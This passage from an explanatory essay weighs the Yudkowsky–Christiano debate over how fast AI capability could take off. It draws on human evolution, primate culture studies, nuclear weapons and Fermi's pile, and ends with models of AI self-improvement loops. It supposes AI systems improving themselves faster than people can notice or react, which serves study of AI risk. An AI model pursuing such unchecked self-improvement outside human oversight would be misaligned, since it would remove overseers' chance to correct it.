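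He adds the premise that natural selection "moves by adding genes, and not too many of them". The ancestor's genes had been selected for solving an ape's problems. If so many new fields came within reach at once, a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must have been enough to open them all. He says the space of possible designs has places where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability". AI developers also search a space of designs and might come across such a place.

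It is unclear how small the addition was. Six million years is perhaps 1% of the history of animal brains, but it is also about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, so the change could consist of thousands of separate improvements rather than a single insight. The precedent supports the claim that a large gain in generality can come late and quickly by evolution's standards. It gives much weaker support to the idea that one team could make the whole gain through one sudden discovery.

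If the important change was simply the tripling in brain size, then a moderately bigger brain seems to bring disproportionately better abilities, and a developer who ran the same AI design on more computers might get a surprisingly large gain. AI Impacts calls this the brain scaling argument. Yudkowsky makes the related point that once a developer has a working AI, they can add a hundred times as many processors, whereas nobody can give a human a brain a hundred times larger.

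AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any level of performance. It would be surprising if they left such a cheap improvement until last. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes developers know about the gains beforehand. A bigger brain also needs much more food, so at every step an ape's gain in intelligence has to bring in enough extra food to support it. A company can run at a loss for years while it builds a bigger model, so it can more easily get through an unprofitable stretch, but it can also more easily spend far too much.

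### What natural selection was favouring

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano accepts that the leap happened but denies that it shows much about AI. He argues that chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Selection on chimpanzees does not mainly favour making technology, doing science or building up culture. Some of what helps a chimpanzee also helps a scientist, and without that overlap humans would never have evolved. But the overlap is loose, so simple changes that selection would not favour might well make a chimpanzee much better at science.

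There are two reasons why selection did not favour something so valuable. First, a skill's value to descendants a thousand generations later does not affect whether selection favours it now. Second, selection acts mostly on individuals, and an individual gains very little by passing knowledge on to the next generation, although a group gains a great deal if everyone does so. As conditions change, a skill that once brought no advantage can begin to bring a large one. Selection then favours the skill, and it improves quickly from a low base.

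According to the competition argument, humans could leap ahead in scientific ability because evolution had not been selecting for it. Similarly, shipbuilders could have approached the enormous size of the *Great Eastern* earlier if they had seen any point in it. Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise steadily because developers will select for it from the beginning. AI Impacts adds that evolution was selecting for an animal's short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that there may have been no leap in that ability. It is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at it than earlier hominids. If there was no such leap, a designer who had aimed at human-like success all along could probably have made creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse.

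Christiano also puts a limit on how far the precedent should move anyone. Suppose you are deciding between two views of intelligence. On the "unusual" view it tends to leap even when people are working hard on it, and on the "ordinary" view it improves like other technologies. The evidence is that it once leapt. By Bayes' rule:

odds of "unusual" afterwards = odds before × P(leap if unusual) ÷ P(leap if ordinary)

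The probability in the numerator cannot exceed 1. The probability in the denominator is at least *s*, the chance, judged beforehand, that selection would neglect scientific ability and then produce a leap in it, because that could happen even if intelligence is ordinary. The odds can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*. Someone who initially gave the unusual view a 20% probability and thinks *s* is 1/2 should end no higher than 33%. If *s* is 1/10, the same person could go as high as 71%.

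The mathematics is correct, so the dispute is about the size of *s*, which Yudkowsky thinks is small. He says that theories that explain away the few contradictory data points we have often do not have very high prior probabilities. He also complains that Christiano never worked out what curve relates effort to ability in evolution, or how the curve should change once people aim at usefulness. In his view, Christiano says only that circumstances were different and then goes back to assuming smoothness.

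Yudkowsky's main reply is about the design of the brain itself. Even if Christiano is right about what selection was and was not favouring, brains shaped by making handaxes and competing with rivals were able to go on to build nuclear reactors, and that breadth is a property of the brains. As Yudkowsky puts it, "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once." Christiano's account can explain why selection took so long to find such a design, but not why the design was so broad once found.

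This reply is right, but it is not enough to establish Yudkowsky's point. The existence of a broad and powerful design does not rule out broad but weak designs on the way to it, and Christiano predicts that developers who want breadth will reach the weak ones first. Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He says we should expect the curve of generality to look at least somewhat different if people are optimizing for it, and he finds it "very plausibly true" that AI will first become general in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

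He thinks such a system could be dangerous in ways early humans were not. The first general primates could not do exact arithmetic, write code or inspect their own memories. An AI that became general at the same depth might already do all of these things, and it might think much faster. It could also have access to methods that master a subject from a large dataset, or that reach superhuman skill at Go within a day of being given the rules. Christiano's sequence of feeble general systems may therefore contain fewer safe steps than it seems to.

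Intermediate species did exist between apes and humans. "Before you can evolve a human," Yudkowsky says, "you can evolve a *Homo erectus*, which is a slightly worse human." The gap between living apes and living people looks wider than it was because the species in between have died out. But those species did not have intermediate effects, and *Homo erectus* never built even a tenth of a civilization. Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful therefore fails in the one natural example, though natural selection did not favor versions for their usefulness.

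### When culture overtook evolution

Christiano's other reply is about speed. Genetic evolution improved hominid minds slowly, and culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and add to, eventually improved hominids' abilities much faster. He sees no reason why culture should have started at full speed. He says the obvious prediction is that it "will overtake evolution exactly when it's as fast as evolution". He likewise expects AI to overtake human researchers when it takes about as long as they do to make a given improvement, rather than first appearing as a system that doubles its ability every ten seconds.

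Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He doubted that anyone could measure this or the speed of AI progress.

Christiano gave a rough answer two weeks later, in a multi-day discussion in September 2021 that he, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript. His best guess is that humans are clever enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, and that evolution was taking about as long to improve cognition meaningfully. He thinks this explains why our species was the one that took off. If our culture had developed more slowly, a smarter successor would have evolved and overtaken us, and if culture could have developed faster, a less intelligent predecessor would have taken off first. He called this "much less of a sure-thing than the AI case", since evolution was not selecting for a species that takes off.

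This explanation is appealing because it makes the timing of the human takeoff a consequence of the race rather than a coincidence, but it is less reassuring than Christiano suggests. If the whole human takeoff took 300,000 years, the part that looks like an explosion, from the first farms to the first reactors, took about 10,000, or one thirtieth. If human researchers need a year to make a meaningful improvement in AI, an AI takeoff with the same proportions would last a year, with the explosive part in the final twelve days. One case cannot establish such proportions, and nobody in the debate defends them. But the example does show that a takeoff can begin at the speed of the process it replaces and still leave very little time at the end.

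Yudkowsky makes a similar conversion. In 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He takes this to mean that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come a month before AI that is great at it. Neither man disputes that there were intermediate stages, but they disagree about whether to time them by the old process or the new one. Anyone hoping for warning needs to know how long the stages last in calendar time.

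Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which cases to group with the human one. Yudkowsky said that natural selection, humans and AGI "form an obvious set with each other", although he thought the differences too vast and the data too scarce for a proper statistical comparison. Christiano asked why the set did not include modern AI, *Homo erectus* and even chimpanzees. He mostly sees differences of degree among animals, and between current and future AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly asked why human-level intelligence should be a special turning point when nobody expects anything special from the first bridge longer than ten metres. One answer is that human-level intelligence was followed by a sudden change in which species dominates the planet. That single example can show that a turning point is possible, but not where the next one lies.

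### How much of human power lies in culture

In the same discussion, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, tried to summarize the dispute in a paragraph. Those he calls catastrophists think that evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, which took hominids from "banana classifiers to spaceship builders". Those he calls gradualists think that brains merely reached a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate, and that spaceships were a product of that culture. Tallinn suggested that they investigate "how thick is culture", meaning whether an AGI might soon stop depending on human culture and reason directly from physics, or whether culture might remain its main environment for at least a decade.

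AI Impacts considered the same possibility in 2018. The group was unsure whether humans succeed because individual humans are vastly more intelligent than apes, or because groups of humans are, through innovations such as language. It said the precedent would be more compelling if individual humans turned out to be radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, especially ones that evolution might indirectly have been improving.

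Herrmann and colleagues had already run a similar comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Some tasks dealt with the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities is larger. Others dealt with the social world, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration. Testing took three to five hours per participant.

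| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical world, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social world, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

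The percentages are the share of correct responses. The children were level with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and far ahead on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills give a growing child access to everything the group knows. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

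This is good evidence for the gradualists, though less clear-cut than the overall scores suggest. Much of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which the study tested with only three trials. On the other two social scales the children's average lead is 20 percentage points, against 38 for the social tasks as a whole. The children and chimpanzees tied overall on causes and tools, but the children did better on three of the four tasks, which required judging a hidden cause or a tool's properties before acting. The chimpanzees drew level because on the fourth task 74% of them used a stick to pull in a reward, against 23% of the children. Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctively human ability might be understanding unobserved causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case. Any physicist needs that ability, and it would be much closer to Yudkowsky's core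 of general reasoning.

The study also compared chimpanzees averaging ten years old with children of two and a half, who had most of their mental development ahead of them. It therefore cannot separate what culture later adds to a child's abilities from what brain maturation would have added anyway. It does show that humans are already remarkably good at learning from others before they excel at much else.

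More recent work has narrowed the apparent difference in social learning between chimpanzees and humans. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. Researchers gave them a box that released peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the untrained chimpanzees learned to use the box.

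Chimpanzees can copy a skill they could not work out alone, which some researchers had thought only humans could do, but they are not very good at it. Fifty of the 64 untrained chimpanzees did not learn. A chimpanzee called Rachel succeeded after watching nine times, while one called Renate watched 406 times and never did. The experiment also does not show any of them improving on the method, which is necessary for culture to accumulate.

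Researchers long thought that only humans had cumulative culture, but several scholars now disagree, according to the 2026 review *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*. The review's examples include Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes. Researchers have followed these macaques' habits for 50 years and describe them as cumulative "at least in a simple form". According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025), humans may differ from their relatives mainly in how faithfully they copy and how often they invent things and spread them. Researchers are also unsure when cumulative culture first appeared among primates. Herrmann and colleagues thought the crucial social skills probably came after the *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, which left few signs of elaborate cultural differences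 between groups.

These findings support Christiano's view that the differences are of degree, but a difference of degree can still have abrupt effects if it takes one species past a threshold. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) reports that chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. This has not led them to metalworking, while humans went from bronze tools to spacecraft in about the same time.

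### Would developers notice in time?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 critique of Christiano's reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly. On average, the first mistake then comes at the tenth learner. At 95% accuracy it comes at the 20th, and at 99% at the 100th. The average is 1 ÷ (1 − accuracy), so halving the error rate doubles how long the skill lasts and gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with another. A steady rise in copying accuracy could therefore produce very little culture for a long time and then a great deal.

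This calculation is a simplification. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species whose accuracy was slowly improving might acquire them one at a time, starting with the easiest. Group size also matters. According to *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity* (2025), larger animal populations have more chances of a rare innovation and more individuals to keep it alive. Still, the calculation shows that the cultural explanation moves the sudden gain from reasoning to copying rather than removing it.

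Ngo broke Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that evolution missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that human developers will keep finding simple and powerful changes to AI, rather than missing them as evolution did. He gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 30%, but said both were hard to define meaningfully.

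Ngo doubted the first because of the possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He thought it 45% likely that the main reason was that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Speech, for instance, is useless without a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. This explanation fits Christiano's view best. But altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often starting among relatives, so Ngo did not think such obstacles could be decisive. He gave 40% to the possibility that cultural skills are not very useful until a species is already clever and sociable enough, and 15% to their being too complex for a less advanced species to acquire. If either of these explanations is right, better selection would not have brought culture much earlier, and AI might also gain a powerful skill suddenly once it had the abilities the skill depends on.

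On the second claim, Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example of it. AI researchers have overlooked large ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks, the technique behind all the leading AI systems today, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of early versions.

An oversight like that may matter more as computers improve. If computing power can replace ideas, a field that misses an idea makes up for it with bigger machines, and the idea adds little when somebody has it later. But if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, the missing idea becomes more valuable every year. A trick that would have brought a modest gain on the computers of 2010 could bring an enormous one if nobody thought of it until 2030. Ngo was very uncertain, but his best guess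 was that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second, because researchers were relying less on knowledge of particular tasks and more on general methods that use a lot of computing.

He also points out that developers do not choose most of the details of a modern AI system. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. This makes it easier to miss an important idea, because researchers' intuitions connect poorly with whatever makes the network work. Developers may also train a different ability from the one they want. Ngo gives GPT-3 as an example of selecting for something easy to measure and hoping that the resulting skills generalize. OpenAI trained it to predict text, much as selection shaped our ancestors through toolmaking and competition with rivals.

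If Christiano's reply needed both of Ngo's claims to be true, and the claims were independent, Ngo's probabilities would give the reply only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo did not draw that conclusion, but called the reply plausible and far from fully convincing. His view shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, partly because the considerations were speculative and covered few of the relevant factors.

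His second question, whether developers will continually pursue *all* simple yet powerful changes, also sets a stricter condition than the gradual view requires. For progress to be gradual, developers need only find most of these changes soon after they become useful, as long as none of those they miss is gigantic. Nor does a developer have to search better than evolution in every respect. Even a clumsy search will tend to increase usefulness if the developer keeps the more useful systems, whereas evolution did not select animals for their potential as engineers. Ngo mentions another reason progress may be smoother, which is that people can fill in for whatever an AI cannot do. An AI that can do half a job can therefore already be worth paying for, while a wild animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive.

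Ngo's point about training is harder to answer. Christiano admits that an ability can go from unimportant to important within a single training run and then improve quickly, but says this does not happen across the AI field as a whole. His claim is plausible for abilities that companies test and sell, because when one company unexpectedly finds such an ability, the others soon try to match it. It is much less plausible for an ability that arises as a by-product and nobody is measuring.

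### Models that begin with human writing

A chimpanzee that became slightly better at absorbing knowledge would find very little knowledge around it to absorb, and that stock of knowledge doesn't grow while the species absorbs so little. A species can stay in that position for millions of years and then change quickly once it gets out. Language models were never in that position, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. A model that gets slightly better at learning from text therefore immediately becomes slightly more useful. The amount of writing available also changes slowly compared with the models, so they don't suddenly get much more to learn from.

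In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues more broadly that the human explosion in capability happened for reasons specific to evolution. One such reason is that before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, because its genes did not record it. Training stores what a model learns in the model itself, and developers can copy the model exactly, so software does not face the copying threshold that may have held apes back for so long.

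If the cultural explanation is mostly right, today's AI has already made the particular leap that made humans powerful. Yudkowsky's claim about possible designs still holds, because human brains can work in fields that played no part in shaping them. The cultural explanation does more to weaken his inference about suddenness, which depends on a long period when nearly all the ability was present but almost none of the benefit. Companies that sell each version of a model have a strong incentive to keep such periods short.

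The cultural explanation does suggest another threshold, though, when AI systems go from learning what humans wrote to adding to it. Knowledge grows at about the speed at which people work as long as they make most of the discoveries, but it can grow at the speed of AI systems once those systems contribute as much as people do and learn from each other's results. On Christiano's reasoning, this change should begin gradually, when the two contributions are about equal. But AI systems could exchange results within seconds, and the human precedent gives no reason to think that growth after that point would be slow.

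The answer to Tallinn's question about culture then depends partly on whether new knowledge mostly has to come from experiments. If it does, AI will have to wait for cells to grow and machines to be built, as human scientists do. AI will wait much less if it can work out most of what it needs from what people have already written down.

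## Nuclear weapons and the first chain reaction

Christiano could explain the human precedent by saying that natural selection was not aimed at producing engineers, but that explanation doesn't work for weapons, because governments wanted bigger explosions and spent heavily to get them. In 1945 the United States exploded bombs thousands of times as powerful for their weight as any earlier ones. Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern of gradual progress, and Yudkowsky lists them among his examples of jumps.

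Christiano doesn't think the exception helps Yudkowsky much. Once physicists understood nuclear fission, they had excellent reasons to expect a jump, and he says he would be fairly persuaded about AI if anyone had reasons nearly as good. Yudkowsky relies more on the first nuclear reactor than on the bomb. In the reactor, a tiny change turned a reaction that died out into one that kept growing. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* warns against confusing the two, because the jump in weapons' power had a different cause.

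### A jump in power but not in value for money

In 1945 the best explosive was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, whereas chemical explosives had differed in power by only a factor of a few. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the Fat Man bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, and still more than 3,000 years ahead when the trend is drawn in other ways. If anything, the comparison understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the explosive material in ordinary bombs.

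The cost figures look very different.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 newer weapons | $400 |

The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. By the end of the 1946 tests, it had produced nine bombs, each as powerful as about 20,000 tons of TNT. At the lower cost estimate, that is $111,000 per ton of explosive power. Even excluding development costs, the early bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power.

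These numbers are rough. The price of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The TNT price leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb. AI Impacts concludes only that it is unclear whether nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar at all.

The first very powerful AI system could resemble the bomb in both cost and power. If it follows the cost figures, it will be so expensive that its owner gets little more for the money than rivals get from ordinary systems. The competition argument implies this, because developers should pay almost any price to pass a valuable threshold early. The same system could still do things that no collection of earlier systems could do, as it would if AI follows the power figures.

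The power figures seem more relevant to danger. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress generally gets smoother as the measure gets closer to what people want, but notes that the reverse may be true of nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs one plane, while dropping 20,000 tons of ordinary bombs at ten tons a plane would take 2,000 planes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive power did not.

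It is also unclear whether competition explains why the costs were so similar. On the usual account, people pass over a project while it is a poor investment and take it up as soon as it becomes a reasonable one, so none becomes an exceptionally good investment first. But a few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible, and so, Grace observes, nobody had considered the investment and rejected it. When governments did consider it, they thought it worth a significant fraction of national income.

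In another post from the same year, *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), she suggests that the bomb may have been cheap for what it could do, but that the United States, which was at war, paid much more to get it sooner. It tried several methods of enriching uranium at once, which made up about half of the project's cost, and other countries later built bombs for much less. I think this is the more useful comparison with AI.

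Companies racing to develop a new method may also spend most of what it is worth on reaching it first. Their financial accounts would then show only gradual change, even if the technology improved suddenly.

The jump in power came from physics. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, and nuclear ones release it from inside the nucleus. In Grace's figures, a kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and a kilogram of uranium about 80 million. Her list has nothing between the best chemical fuel, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the weakest nuclear source, at over 580,000.

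Such a gap doesn't guarantee a jump. Jet-powered cars can go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first ones to take the speed record beat it only slightly, because early versions were bad. An atomic bomb could not easily start out bad, because below a certain mass of material too many neutrons escape for a nuclear explosion to happen. Grace concludes that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones.

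A commenter under her post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with impure plutonium blows itself apart early, and the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. The reply was that even a bomb this small has far more explosive power for its weight than TNT. Neither side established whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945.

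AI would repeat this history only if somebody found a method that was far more powerful than existing ones and had no weak version. Language models have had many weak versions. If general AI develops from them, the history of the bomb is a poor basis for predicting how it will arrive.

### What other technologies can say about a new mechanism

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the bomb shows how little one can learn from the history of technology. In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, he imagines an alien who visits in 1800 and says that totally new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy cities. Bensinger says the history of ships and buildings is almost no help in estimating how likely the first such bomb is to destroy the Earth as well, because that depends on how the bomb works, and no law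 of nature requires new things to start with small effects.

Shah would begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. If one technology in twenty had produced a sudden jump in something people care about, he would start at about 5%. Learning that the bomb used entirely new physics should then raise his estimate well above 5%, though he would still give the other cases some weight, since they might share some cause that nobody has noticed. For AI he also starts at about 5%, but sees no detail that should change his estimate much.

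He compares this to a claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house. If you know nothing about her, you can reasonably put the chance below 10%, because most people don't have one. If you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, you should raise your estimate. Bensinger responds with the example of a bookshop. Most shops don't sell books, but once you know you are in a bookshop, it would be silly to worry about how few other shops sell them. He thinks inventing AGI is like inventing a new human, and humans have already taken over the world once.

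A starting probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, is easier to overturn than it sounds. If a fact about AI is ten times as likely to be true of technologies that jump as of those that don't, learning it raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Nuclear physics offered much stronger evidence. So although the base rate matters a lot to someone who knows nothing special about AI, it hardly matters to someone with a well-supported theory of how intelligence works.

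Ngo took a middle position. He found it fairly convincing that facts about physics are weak evidence about intelligence, but thought we could still learn something about people from history. For example, if great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely than a route that does. Bensinger replied that you still couldn't infer from this how big the explosion at the end of either route would be.

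By the end they mostly agreed on what was in dispute. Shah said the main question was whether AGI involves anything comparable to totally new physics, and guessed that it doesn't, especially if it comes soon. He saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from the neural networks that recognise images. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, which supports his guess.

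Yet this similarity doesn't clearly favour gradual progress. Bensinger said he was relying on the known example of humans, not on mysterious new physics. If brains and neural networks are the same kind of thing, the sudden rise of humans becomes more relevant to AI, and neural networks might also cross whatever threshold human ancestors crossed. Shah's argument rules out a different reason for expecting a jump.

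The 1800 example is also hard to judge fairly because everyone knows how it turned out. The parable *uncontrollable super powerful explosives* describes a gradualist and a catastrophist arguing about such weapons in advance, and readers are meant to judge them only on what they knew. A gradualist with no knowledge of nuclear physics could have reasoned well and still been wrong.

### Fermi's pile

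On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi tested a large pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The pile had just reached its 57th layer. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1, because each generation of fissions is then smaller than the last.

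Yudkowsky tells the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept *k* below 1 until he was ready. The team pulled out the last rod a little at a time, and the radiation rose and levelled off after each pull. Fermi then ordered them to pull it out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, with *k* at 1.0006. He let the reaction run for 28 minutes, and the radiation doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold in total.

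In 2021 Yudkowsky made the comparison using values of 0.999 and 1.001 for the neutron multiplication factor, *k*. After *n* generations, a reaction's size has changed by a factor of *k* to the power *n*.

| *k* | Size after 1,000 generations | Size after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

Over 10,000 generations, a 0.2% difference in *k* changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million. In Fermi's pile, where a generation took about a tenth of a second on average, that many would last about 17 minutes.

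Yudkowsky thinks a self-improvement loop could behave in a similar way. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement, the process soon stops and the AI seems unremarkable. If a small gain in ability raises that average to slightly more than one, the improvements keep coming, so a smooth rise in ability can have abruptly different effects.

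He admits that the analogy is inexact. Every fission is much like the last, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same piece of code twice, so it has to keep finding new ones. Another difference is that people set a pile's *k* by adding uranium or moving rods, and the neutrons don't change it. An AI's improvements would change its own multiplication factor, raising it if they made the AI better at research and lowering it if they used up the easy discoveries.

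The pile also gave more warning than the table suggests. Below *k* = 1, each fission started from outside leads to *k* more, then *k*², and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). That total is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, which is why the radiation in Chicago kept levelling off at higher values as *k* rose. If AI worked like this, with human researchers supplying the outside improvements, progress would already have doubled in speed when the loop was only halfway to sustaining itself.

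How much warning a nearly critical pile gives depends on how quickly *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, rises. Christiano wrote that merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile had also come before the first critical one, "one hour earlier". Fermi had calculated in advance which layer would make the pile critical, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

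### A slower loop that starts earlier

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano replies that if some AI could take off in a day, then years earlier there was one that could take off in a month, and that one would have taken off first. He therefore expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is only about as fast as they are.

In the later discussion he said that even GPT-3 could start improving itself with very little engineering, though much more slowly than humans did. In practice, its computers would break before it learned to repair them. He thinks AI will be able to keep itself running long before it can outpace human civilisation, and that only the second threshold matters.

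The multiplication factor determines whether a loop grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes. If a round takes a year when improvement first sustains itself, Christiano is right that people will see it coming, but if a round takes an hour, Yudkowsky's picture is much closer to the truth. Fermi could control his pile because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, come out seconds or minutes late, which lengthens the average round. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, considers what would have happened if some unknown effect had pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react. The reaction would no longer have needed the late neutrons, and would have doubled many times a second.

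Christiano's own numbers show how quickly a loop that begins slowly can speed up. He imagines AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again in six months and again in three. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the series is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months

Research goes twice as fast after 12 months, four times as fast after 18, eight times after 21 and sixteen times after 22.5. In theory, infinitely many more doublings fit into the last six weeks of the second year. So this takeoff would start gradually enough for everyone to notice but still end very abruptly.

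No real process completes infinitely many doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that progress can reach infinity only if the generation time, meaning the time for one cycle of the loop, shrinks towards zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but training a new model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Each of these times probably has a minimum.

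A minimum doubling time would prevent infinite growth, but growth would still be very fast. Suppose that no doubling in Christiano's series can take less than a month. The first four doublings would proceed as before, and then research speed would double every month, increasing about 4,000-fold in the following year.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI Impacts objected to the whole idea in 2018, arguing that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough or far enough to dominate anything. It said that a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could change its mind. Several such models now exist, and their results depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

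One such model, which the Forethought paper describes, tracks the efficiency of AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Two things hold them back. Researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number doesn't double their output, and each advance makes the next one harder. In symbols:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ (number of AI researchers)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

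Here λ is at most 1, and lower values mean more duplicated work. A higher β means ideas run out faster. With the number of computers fixed, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β.

In the model, each further doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/λ − 1) times as long as the one before. Christiano's halving series requires this factor to be 1/2.

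| β ÷ λ | Successive doublings, in months | All doublings finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas never get harder to find) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | never |

The halving series holds only if β is zero, which is very optimistic about research. But if the extra difficulty cancels only half the benefit from extra researchers, the doublings still speed up and the whole process takes less than three and a half years. These figures leave out limits on generation time and any growth in the number of computers. They also leave out gains in intelligence, as opposed to efficiency, so the true loop could be faster than in the model.

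People have already used AI to improve the algorithms that train neural networks, find faster ways of multiplying matrices, write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. The Forethought paper calls these minor examples of partial automation. They show that a feedback loop exists in which AI helps improve AI, but not that the loop can sustain itself.

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the project's total time, which includes waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2021, when he asked whether Christiano's forecast would fail if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the overall speed, including real-world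 delays, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers held it back permanently.

Better measurements might not settle the matter either. Near the boundary, a tiny difference decides whether growth speeds up or fades, and estimates of AI ability are far too rough to detect it. The Forethought paper adds that a loop that looks weak over one period can become strong later, and a strong one can become weak, so a few years of data can't confirm or rule out an explosion. It suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for training new models. These reports would show how long a round takes now and whether rounds are getting shorter, which would help with the question that divides Yudkowsky and Christiano.

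The feedback loop could matter even if it didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stayed at that level, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

### What rivals do to the loop

Competition makes an early, slow start more likely. A company that kept AI out of its research would risk falling behind its rivals, so somebody will use it there as soon as it helps at all. Unused ability is then less likely to build up and take effect all at once, the case in which Christiano conceded a sudden takeoff. This supports the gradual view of how the loop begins, but it is little evidence of how fast the loop can become.

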